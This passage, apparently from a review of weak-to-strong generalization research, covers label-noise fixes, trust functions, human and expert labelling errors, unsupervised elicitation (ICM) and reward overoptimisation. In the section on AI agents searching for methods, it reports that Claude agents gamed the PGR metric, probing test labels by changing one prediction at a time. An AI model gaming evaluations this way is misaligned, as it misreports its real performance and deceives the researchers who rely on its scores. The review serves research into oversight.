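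Agreement between the two models also shows copying. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and the student gives the same answer on 80% of questions, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistake on at least 10% of all questions. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on every kind of task and for every model size.

Yet fine-tuning on weak labels also made the right answer easier to extract from the student's internal activations. A linear classifier trained with gold labels on the activations of a frozen base model averaged 72% accuracy. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, well above the accuracy of the weakly trained model's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels gave 82%. So a student's activations can represent the right answer more clearly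 than its output does. This fits Mallen and Belrose's finding that training on a few good labels works well after training on many bad ones.

### Fixes that helped on some tasks

The best result came from a confidence loss, which lets the student train partly on its own verdicts. For each example, the training target becomes

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

where the student's verdict is rounded to 0 or 1, and α rises early in training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct and the student gives it 20%. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student up towards 0.70. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so the student moves slightly further away from its supervisor.

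On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The researchers had balanced the datasets so that half the answers were "yes", and they set the cut-off for rounding so that half of the student's verdicts in each batch were "yes" too. This cut-off made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few, and a developer may not know the proportion needed to set it.

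The other tasks needed other fixes:

- In chess, bootstrapping worked best. The smallest model trains a slightly larger one, which trains a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. On language tasks this helped only a little, and on reward modelling it did not help at all.
- In reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without telling it which ones people preferred. This added 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. With the ideal stopping point as well, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4.

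Many standard remedies for noisy labels failed in preliminary tests, including stronger regularisation, a loss function designed to resist label noise, updating only a small set of parameters, and training the model to give consistent answers to rephrased questions. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not at 70% to 80%. Burns and colleagues did not tune these methods carefully, so some may work better than they did in these tests.

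A developer would need to know which kind of task they have before using one of the successful fixes, and these experiments don't show how to tell without gold labels.

### Repeating the experiment on open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Four of its 25 datasets were too easy to be informative, and PGR was positive on all of the other 21. EleutherAI computed PGR from the chance that a model rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Its standard recipe included a version of the confidence loss, so its main result doesn't strictly test plain fine-tuning, although plain fine-tuning performed about as well.

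The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the effect was not significant in either of EleutherAI's two statistical tests (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). If the datasets were independent, 16 or more wins would happen by luck only about 1.3% of the time, so the loss may have helped slightly on most datasets and done more harm on a few. Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit for models of roughly this size.

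None of EleutherAI's other changes helped consistently:

- The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. EleutherAI expected this to limit copying, because a copy that imitated the first student perfectly would be no worse than the first student. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement.
- A penalty on uncertain predictions, and training only on the examples where the student was unsure, were no better than plain fine-tuning.
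- Simple classifiers trained on Llama's internal activations sometimes beat the student but did poorly on many datasets. Using them to relabel the data, or to remove the 10% of labels they disagreed with most, also did worse than plain fine-tuning.

EleutherAI suggests that plain fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. But all the fixes relied on the supervisor's labels and the student's own tendencies, so they would also fail if the student needed information that neither contained. EleutherAI concludes that developers would still need a more reliable signal than ordinary human labels to check that a model had generalised in the right direction.

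In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the same network learns from weak labels after different amounts of pretraining, a comparison missing from the experiments with corrupted labels. They used 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models whose developers published versions saved throughout pretraining. On each snapshot, they trained a linear classifier to pick the more helpful or less harmful of two replies, using labels from a model of about one billion parameters.

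Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones beat it, and accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. The best predictor of success was how well a linear classifier could already detect the concept from the snapshot's activations. This explained about 90% of the variation in one setting, and overall it was a better predictor than how well the snapshot modelled text.

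This is good evidence that the baseline depends on pretraining. It is weaker evidence that pretraining protects a model from wrong labels, because a student with poor features would also learn little from correct labels. Yao and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the supervisor's errors. If they are right, longer pretraining alone would not make up for bad labels.

### AI agents look for a better method

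In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to a team of AI agents at Anthropic. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, so the two models had about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. There were three tasks, each with a second test set that differed from the training data:

| Task | Training data | Second test set |
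|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chat replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking answers to maths problems | DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US school competition |
| Checking computer programs | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods by hand. These were plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, training only on the confident labels, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best PGR on the chat task was 0.23, so plain fine-tuning scored no higher than that. This agrees with OpenAI's poor reward-modelling results, and judging which reply is better seems to be a hard case for the baseline.

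Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the chat task for five days, with a different starting direction each. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The report describes several of the methods they found:

| What the method does | PGR on chat |
|---|---|
| Finds a direction in the student's activations that seems to track truth, favours labels that agree with it, then adjusts the student to give the same verdict when the two replies swap places | 0.93 |
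| Estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects it (posterior label modelling) | 0.78 |
| Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own grouping of the data | 0.75 |
| Trains first on the supervisor's most confident labels, then more gently on all of them | 0.68 |
| Softens the labels that the student finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

Posterior label modelling deserves a closer look because it deals directly with errors that depend on the example. It works as follows.

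1. Ask the untrained student which of the two replies is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders of the replies. With three prompts this gives six opinions per comparison, and their average serves as a prior, the starting estimate of which reply is better.
2. For each comparison, record the supervisor's confidence, the student's average opinion, how much the six opinions vary, and whether the student and the supervisor agree.
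3. Use these features to estimate how often the supervisor picks reply A when A is better and how often it picks A when B is better. No correct answers are available, so the method looks for the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the prior with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule. The result, the posterior, is a new probability that A is better.
5. Sharpen the confident posteriors and soften the uncertain ones, then fine-tune the student on them.
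6. Use the trained student's opinions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and recompute the posteriors. Do this twice.

Suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. On comparisons like this one, the supervisor picks B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

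so the student trains on a target that favours A, against the label. If the supervisor were reliable on such comparisons, picking B 95% of the time when B is better and 5% when A is better, the same calculation would give 0.17 and the label would win.

The method can correct the supervisor only where the student's initial answer is better. If both models make the same mistake, their agreement makes the wrong label look more trustworthy. Li and Cai proved that comparing models cannot reveal this kind of shared error without some correct answers.

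The PGR of 0.97 also overstates what a developer could achieve in practice. The agents never saw the gold labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time, so each submission gave them a little information about those labels. The score of the method that starts with confident labels suggests that this feedback mattered. The method uses only the supervisor's labels and confidence, yet it scored 0.68, while the researchers' own version of training on confident labels scored at most 0.23. The gentler second stage may explain part of the difference, but hundreds of hours of tuning against the gold labels probably explain some of it too. The agents also gamed the metric outright, for instance by changing one prediction at a time to work out test labels from the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports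 that the team disqualified the entries it caught.

New tasks were a fairer test of the methods, and the researchers could adjust settings but not change the method. The best method from the chat task reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the best hand-tuned result. Another method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

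They then tried one idea at production scale, training Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which chat reply was more helpful. The technical report identifies the idea as posterior label modelling, and Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on a small model, but in the production test its best configuration gained only 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. According to the report, the base model's initial judgments on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, and they suspect, plausibly, that letting it reason first would work better.

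### Learning which labels to trust

Several of the agents' methods amount to guessing which weak labels are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to do this. The network uses the supervisor's internal state just after it answers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They fit it on a dataset with gold labels, then apply it to a different dataset without gold labels, keep the highest-scoring answers and fine-tune the student on them.

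For general knowledge, they trained the trust function on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and used it to filter labels on five other multiple-choice tests. With Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor, 98% of the labels it kept were correct, although the supervisor's own accuracy on the tests was only 52.6%. These are the accuracies for three of the students:

| Student (supervisor's accuracy) | No training | Plain weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Gold labels |
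|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B (43.1%) | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B (43.1%) | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B (52.6%) | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Filtered labels were statistically as good as the same number of gold labels for five of the eight students, better for one and worse for two.

These figures also show a weakness of PGR. Plain fine-tuning of OLMo2-13B has a PGR of 0.83 (31.6/38.1), but the student would have had a PGR of 0.81 with no training, because it already performed far better than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student. By that measure, plain fine-tuning achieved only 12% of the improvement that gold labels would have brought, and filtering achieved 96%. For Qwen3-14B, plain fine-tuning achieved 87%, so the baseline's success varied widely between two model families on the same tests.

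On competition maths, the researchers trained the trust function on one set of problems, used it to filter a supervisor's solutions to harder problems, and tested the students on AIME problems. The weakest supervisor solved only 4.3% of these. An 8-billion-parameter student improved from 18.9% to 26.0% with plain training on this supervisor's labels, to 26.6% with filtering, and to 27.4% with gold labels instead. Plain training did almost as well as the alternatives, which suggests that much of the gain came from practice on the problems rather than from accurate labels.

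The most surprising result came from chess, where Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on filtered labels from a supervisor that solved 6.9%. It solved 38.1% with unfiltered labels and 39.9% with gold ones. Gold labels on just the puzzles the filter kept gave 43.6%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles. The kept puzzles tended to be easier, but training on equally easy puzzles chosen at random did not help the largest students. The chess program Stockfish rated some of the "wrong" moves that the filter kept above the official solution. Bootstrapping through intermediate models raised the score to 48.2%.

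The trust function worked on new datasets in the same format, such as another multiple-choice test, but much less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Such shifts are also a problem for the baseline itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that when supervisors label data unlike the data they learned from, plain fine-tuning often leaves the student worse than its supervisors. The paper's remedy is to use several supervisors and learn during training how much weight to give each one. The student usually gives the most weight to the best supervisor, without being told which one that is.

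Trust functions need gold labels for a similar task and access to the supervisor's internal state, and both requirements limit their use with human labellers. Researchers can read the activations of a small language model but not those of a person. A version for human labels would have to use other clues, such as the labeller's stated confidence or the time they spent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

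### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues worry mainly that people will be easier to imitate than small models and that pretraining text already contains answers to many test questions. Both concerns suggest that the results are too optimistic. Future models may also learn in ways that nobody can foresee. The experiments omit two important parts of real training as well. Most of the tasks have short answers, and none of the students was used to train another model that could exploit its mistakes.

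The photograph experiment partly addresses the concern about pretraining text. DINO was pretrained without category labels, yet its students recovered 42% to 58% of the gap. Pretraining can therefore prepare a model for a task without showing it the answers. But photographs of the same kind of object look alike, so the categories may be easy to find without labels. It's less clear that sound and unsound safety research would be as easy to tell apart.

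Students imitate some patterns of labelling errors more easily than others. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest examples, students learned these errors much faster than they learned an equal number of natural mistakes made by a small model. Human labellers who lose patience with long answers would produce similar errors.

A student's gain also depends on how much its mistakes overlap with its supervisor's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found that students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. Similarity here means how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Two models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time if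 their mistakes were independent, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they instead agree 91% of the time, that is halfway from 82% to perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence.

If a base model shares more mistakes with human labellers than with a small model, the baseline will work less well with people than these experiments suggest. It could also share fewer, since small models learn from much the same text as the base model. Goel and colleagues compared models only with each other. They found that more capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, which is a problem for developers who hope to replace human labellers with strong models.

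Two details of the set-up probably favour the student as well. The supervisors learned their task from gold labels, which nobody could provide to people working on questions beyond human ability. On the language and reward-modelling tasks, the supervisor's labels were also probabilities, so a wrong label of 55% gave the student evidence that the supervisor was unsure, which a person's tick or cross would not.

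However, PGR could be higher with human experts than in these experiments, because experts are far more capable than a model at the level of GPT-2, and PGR rose with the supervisor's ability on both language tasks and chess. The gap between people and the first models to surpass them may also be much smaller than the largest gaps in these experiments. To test how much all these differences matter, Burns and colleagues proposed replacing the small model with people who know less than the student, such as eight-year-olds.

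## Experiments with labels from real people

A small language model's mistakes are only a substitute for human mistakes. Whether the baseline works with real labellers depends on how often they are wrong and how many of their errors they have in common.

### How often people agree

In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, people who compared 300 randomly chosen pairs of replies agreed with each other on nearly 80% of them. The paper gives 60% to 75% as a point of comparison.

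Agreement translates into an error rate if every comparison has a right answer and labellers make mistakes independently. If each labeller is wrong with probability ρ, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ρ)² + ρ²

Agreement of 80% then means about 11% of the labels are wrong, and agreement of 60% means about 28%. The real error rate could be higher, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing, or lower, because some disagreements aren't mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous questions and differing values, and in such cases there may be no gold label to recover.

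People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight, though with so small a sample this difference could be chance. By the formula above, people with stable preferences would agree with themselves 68% of the time if they picked the wrong reply one time in five. Errors like these are random, so a developer can compensate by collecting more labels.

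These ten people agreed with themselves about as often as different people agree with each other in other studies. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in preference data comes from individuals being inconsistent.

The label noise doesn't seem to come from a few careless workers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each annotator's ratings vary within a theme, relative to random answers. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, and their consistency varied smoothly, with no separate group of bad annotators. This is discouraging for methods such as REALM, which estimate each annotator's reliability and gain most when good and bad annotators differ sharply.

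Published datasets can also look more consistent than their labellers were. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared outputs, and the researchers dropped 15% of the samples because the students could not agree which output was better. This is sensible, but it departs from the baseline, which trains on unfiltered labels.

### Wrong answers from experts

Experts make many mistakes too when the questions are hard. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for testing AI systems, with official answers from the specialists who wrote them. The paper reports that experts disagreed with the official answers 15.4% of the time. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert counted as disagreement.

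FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, then checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*). Haste probably contributed. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Physics was somewhat better, with *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reporting wrong or unphysical answers to 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions.

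Expert labels for ordinary work are probably more accurate than this. The organisers kept questions where leading models' answers differed from the official answer, and a question can pass that filter because its official answer is wrong.

Experts get many answers wrong even in mathematics, where right answers are unusually clear. FrontierMath is a collection of research-level problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which maintains it, announced errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 removals among the original 350 problems. Before the audit, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and cautiously estimated that 10% had errors, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. A developer who estimates label quality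 from the errors found so far could underestimate the error rate by just as much.

Epoch called the errors "small but critical". Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher after the corrections but the rankings stayed similar. Errors like these can therefore leave model rankings mostly unchanged and still be bad training data.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions fixed only the explanation or the notation, so a revised question did not necessarily have a wrong answer. One question with a wrong answer described a small model that drafts text and a large model that accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the rate at which the large model accepts pieces if the two models are identical. In theory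 the rate is 1, but the official answer was "less than 1", because its writer had confused the theory with tiny numerical differences between the software routines that run the models on a graphics chip.

On questions where the problem or answer had changed, leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 20% to 50%. Training on the original answers would have penalised a model for many correct answers. The gain somewhat overstates the errors in the original answers, since the team also repaired faulty questions and used models' answers as evidence when making corrections. This may have biased the corrections towards the models' answers.

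A developer can estimate labellers' accuracy without knowing the truth about every item. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a version of the planted-flaw test that Leike suggested. The researchers introduced errors modelled on real AI mistakes into sentences from AI-written research reports, then hid the altered sentences among the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking. The test measures how many planted errors the specialists catch, but real errors could be harder to spot.

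### Which errors people share

Many labellers share a preference for superficial qualities such as length or agreement with the user, so the effects of this preference do not average out as slips and changes of mind do. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* tests whether unreliable labels explain why reward models favour such qualities. It trains reward models using an estimate of how well each annotator's feedback should match their true preferences. These models gave more weight to factual accuracy, which suggests that unreliable annotators caused at least part of the bias.

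When labellers disagree about substance, the effect of a bias they share can get worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of comparisons reflecting opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text formatting, plausibly because the opposite preferences cancelled out. Suppose half the labellers prefer short, direct answers, half prefer thorough ones, and nearly all slightly prefer neat bullet points. Collecting more labels would then make the preference for bullet points clearer.

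Annotators who agree often can still make the same errors. In *TaP*, language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. They could have been more accurate than the humans, or they could have had the same biases as each other. Shared biases would fit the results of Goel and colleagues.

### How a model can label its own data

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) compared training Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on their own labels and on human labels. If a model does better after training on its own labels, the human labels must have failed to elicit some of what it knew. This paper came out a year before Wen, Qiu and colleagues' experiment with teams of AI agents.

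Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the method they introduced, searches for a set of labels that make sense together. Each example is a claim to mark true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The score for a set of labels D has two parts:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. Each label is hidden in turn, and the base model sees all the other labelled claims and assigns a probability to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can detect. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

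Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's automatic tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

There are 16 ways to label these claims, but claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4, which leaves four. Suppose the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9 when the labels are false, true, false, true, because they match its concept of harmlessness. If every label is reversed, the labels are still consistent but don't fit the word "harmless", so suppose the probability is 0.6. In the other two cases, honesty and cheating both count as harmless or neither does, which fits no familiar concept, so suppose it is 0.2. The first labelling then has the highest P(D),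 at about −0.4, compared with −2.0 for the reversed one and −6.4 for the other two.

Real datasets have far too many possible labellings to check them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, usually one that is logically related to those already labelled. It can also be an old one, which allows the search to correct early mistakes.
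3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples involved and keep the one with the best score.
5. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by some amount d, accept it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and declines.
6. Repeat from step 2. When the search ends, fine-tune the base model on the labels, or use them as worked examples in a prompt.

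Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape a poor start. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth.

People still choose the examples, the consistency rules and the wording of the claims. The reversed labels in the illustration are as consistent as the correct ones and are less likely only because of the meaning of "harmless".

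### Human labels against the model's own

| Task | Human labels | Gold labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | Not tested | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Not tested | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | Not tested | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | Prompting only | 80.5% | 79.7% |

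The Alpaca result is the most direct evidence about the baseline. Its training labels came from real people, one per comparison, and the model did 2.5 percentage points better without them, so training on them did not bring out everything the model could already do. The difference is small, however, at about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. Labels from GPT-4o did no better than human ones, scoring 65.2%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human labels in GPT-4o's own training may limit its judgement.

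The gold labels for the Alpaca test are also human opinions, each the majority verdict of four people. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the test counts that preference as correct. The experiment therefore shows that ICM predicted the majority's choice better than training on individual choices did, but not whether either model avoided mistakes that most people share. It also has no model trained on majority verdicts to provide a ceiling, so a PGR cannot be calculated.

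Guessing an author's gender is a better example of a task where models outperform people. The gold labels came from the bloggers' own profiles. Five native speakers, hired online for their experience in reading and writing, were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, and their labels for 48 training pairs were 53.8% accurate. Wen and colleagues used the human-labelled training pairs as worked examples in a prompt, but these did not bring out the model's full ability, while the gold and ICM labels brought accuracy to about 80%.

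This is a weak test of the baseline because it uses prompting instead of fine-tuning and the labels were only slightly more accurate than chance. Even if the errors were random, matching the information in one gold label would take about 170 labels that are 53.8% accurate (1/0.076²), and there were only 48 pairs.

The nearly random labels may even have hurt performance. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the gender task in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* and found that the base model scored about 75% with no examples, ten points more than Wen and colleagues had reported. Adding examples with random labels made it significantly worse. Gold labels in the prompt raised the score only to about 78%, so there was much less hidden ability to elicit than the original figures implied.

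### Labels that are equally accurate but wrong in different places

Training on ICM's labels worked almost as well as training on gold labels, even though some of ICM's labels are wrong. This may be because pretrained models are robust to a moderate number of wrong labels, in which case human labels of the same accuracy should work just as well. To test this, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some gold labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set of labels as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results.

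So it matters which labels are wrong, as well as how many. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. Even after training on gold labels, the model got 8% of TruthfulQA claims wrong. If ICM's wrong labels are on claims like those, they do little harm, because the model would have got similar claims wrong anyway. Random errors mostly fall on claims the model would get right, so they conflict with that understanding.

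The accuracy of human labels is therefore not enough to predict how well a baseline model trained on them will perform. Human errors could be less harmful than random ones where people and the model find the same questions hard, or more harmful where people share a misconception that the model can imitate. The most informative comparison would use equally accurate human labels, ICM labels and randomly corrupted labels, but this experiment had only the last two.

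This test also provides little evidence about robustness in large training sets, because a prompt holds few examples (160 on Alpaca) and random errors do the most damage when labels are scarce. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the original prompts ended in a stray space, which made the model predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space helped most when the prompt contained random labels, so the space may have exaggerated the harm from random errors in this test.

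### A chat assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM with the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. They started with the Claude Sonnet 4 base model and 5,000 pairs of replies. Many of these were too long to fit together in a prompt, so they used a variant of ICM that fine-tunes the model on most of the data, relabels the rest and repeats this for each part. They trained one reward model on the resulting labels and another on production-quality human labels. They then used each reward model to train a chat assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, with tasks in maths, coding and following instructions.

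The two assistants scored equally well on average under the production reward model for Claude Opus 4. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Wen and colleagues think the human labels were more accurate on maths and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong. That would fit the view that the baseline works best where people judge well. But the Opus reward model was probably trained on human preferences too, so it may share some of the raters' biases, and a reply it scores highly is not necessarily better.

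ICM did less well when the reward models were tested directly. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the Sonnet 4 reward model trained on 5,000 human-labelled examples was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM on the same number. On two especially hard parts of the test, the human-label model reached 66%, while most of the others were close to chance. ICM did better when human labels were scarce. Training with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs outperformed training on 512 human labels by 6% with Sonnet 4 and by 15.2% with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

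The paper's first version had reported that ICM clearly outperformed human labels. Wen and colleagues used production data with nearly 400,000 comparisons. ICM labelled 6,000 of them, and a reward model trained on those 6,000 then labelled the rest. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels. A Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained with it won 60% of head-to-head comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart.

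However, both reward models in that version came from an older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, which Wen and colleagues called an oversight. The Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic released, which was trained for much longer on more data, won 92% of comparisons against the same human-supervised assistant. Beating that assistant therefore did not mean beating the best that human labels could do. The later results suggest that the choice of model mattered, because ICM was slightly ahead of training on 5,000 human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but behind it with Sonnet 4. At least in this comparison, the stronger model made better use of good human labels.

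### How far the results hold up

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing ICM. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had got through 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to 60%. They confirmed with the original team that they had used the same settings.

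Much simpler methods came close to the published results. One collects the model's predictions, makes them logically consistent, uses them as examples for the next round of predictions, and repeatedly fine-tunes the model on the resulting predictions. This method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on gold labels. The broader finding that a model can do well on these tasks without human labels therefore looks better supported than ICM itself.

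It may hold only for small datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Accuracy with gold labels rose by about ten points, while the unsupervised methods gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. With that many examples, fine-tuning probably teaches the model something new. Wen and colleagues describe each Alpaca training label as a single human judgement. If Shrivastava and colleagues used those as their gold labels, much of the improvement on Alpaca came from ordinary human labels, and the baseline would have overtaken ICM just by using more of them.

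The TruthfulQA result has a separate flaw, because the consistency rule leaked information about the gold labels. When several answers to a question had the same gold label, the rule forced the model to give them the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule made the model mark them all true or all false. A model that knows London is a capital can therefore label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them.

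Test questions may also have appeared in the models' pretraining data, which would make the right answers unusually easy to elicit. Wen and colleagues could not check the data used for Llama. They point out that the untrained models scored close to chance and that the questions were in a new format, but the faulty prompts may have lowered those scores. This problem is less of a concern for the Sonnet 4 experiment because its training data was not in the pretraining set.

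All these tasks also favour unsupervised methods, because none involves a popular false belief that the model could follow instead of the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that such datasets can make these methods look better than they are. ICM searches for a coherent set of labels, and labels that reflect a widespread misconception can also be coherent. Dropping human labels does not remove human errors that the model learned in pretraining.

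Some information can come only from people. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of paired poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favoured ones that mention the sun. Even noisy human labels would have contained some evidence of that preference.

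## Experiments that optimise a model against poor feedback

In the experiments described so far, a model learned from a fixed set of labels. In RLHF, a model trained this way scores answers, and a second model is trained to write answers that score highly. These include any wrong answers that score well, so a scoring mistake that is rare on ordinary answers can become common.

Take a judge who is right about 95% of the answers a model ordinarily writes. Half the answers are correct, and the judge gives them 8 out of 10. Another 45% are obviously wrong and get 2. The last 5% are wrong but cite invented statistics, and the judge gives them 9. A developer generates several candidates for each question and keeps the one with the highest score:

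| Candidates | Chosen answer is correct | Chosen answer scores 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 77% | 96% |
| 20 | 36% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | Over 99.9% |

Choosing among four candidates mostly removes obvious mistakes. With 100, at least one candidate almost certainly cites invented statistics, and it gets the highest score. This decline in quality is called overoptimisation, which means pursuing a score past the point where a higher score still indicates a better answer. The scores keep rising as the answers get worse, so they can't be used to detect the decline.

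Random errors would not have this effect. If the judge swapped the scores of 8 and 2 on a random 5% of answers, accuracy would rise as the number of candidates grew and level off at about 95%.

Reinforcement learning does a similar search gradually, by making high-scoring answers more likely. It can also find mistakes that were too rare to appear among the model's original answers.

### Poor demonstrations and poor comparisons

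In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested both stages of the usual training process with unreliable supervision. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. The second trains it on comparisons between its own answers. For the second stage they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started.

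In most of the experiments a small model supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. There were four set-ups:

| Task | Supervisor | Student |
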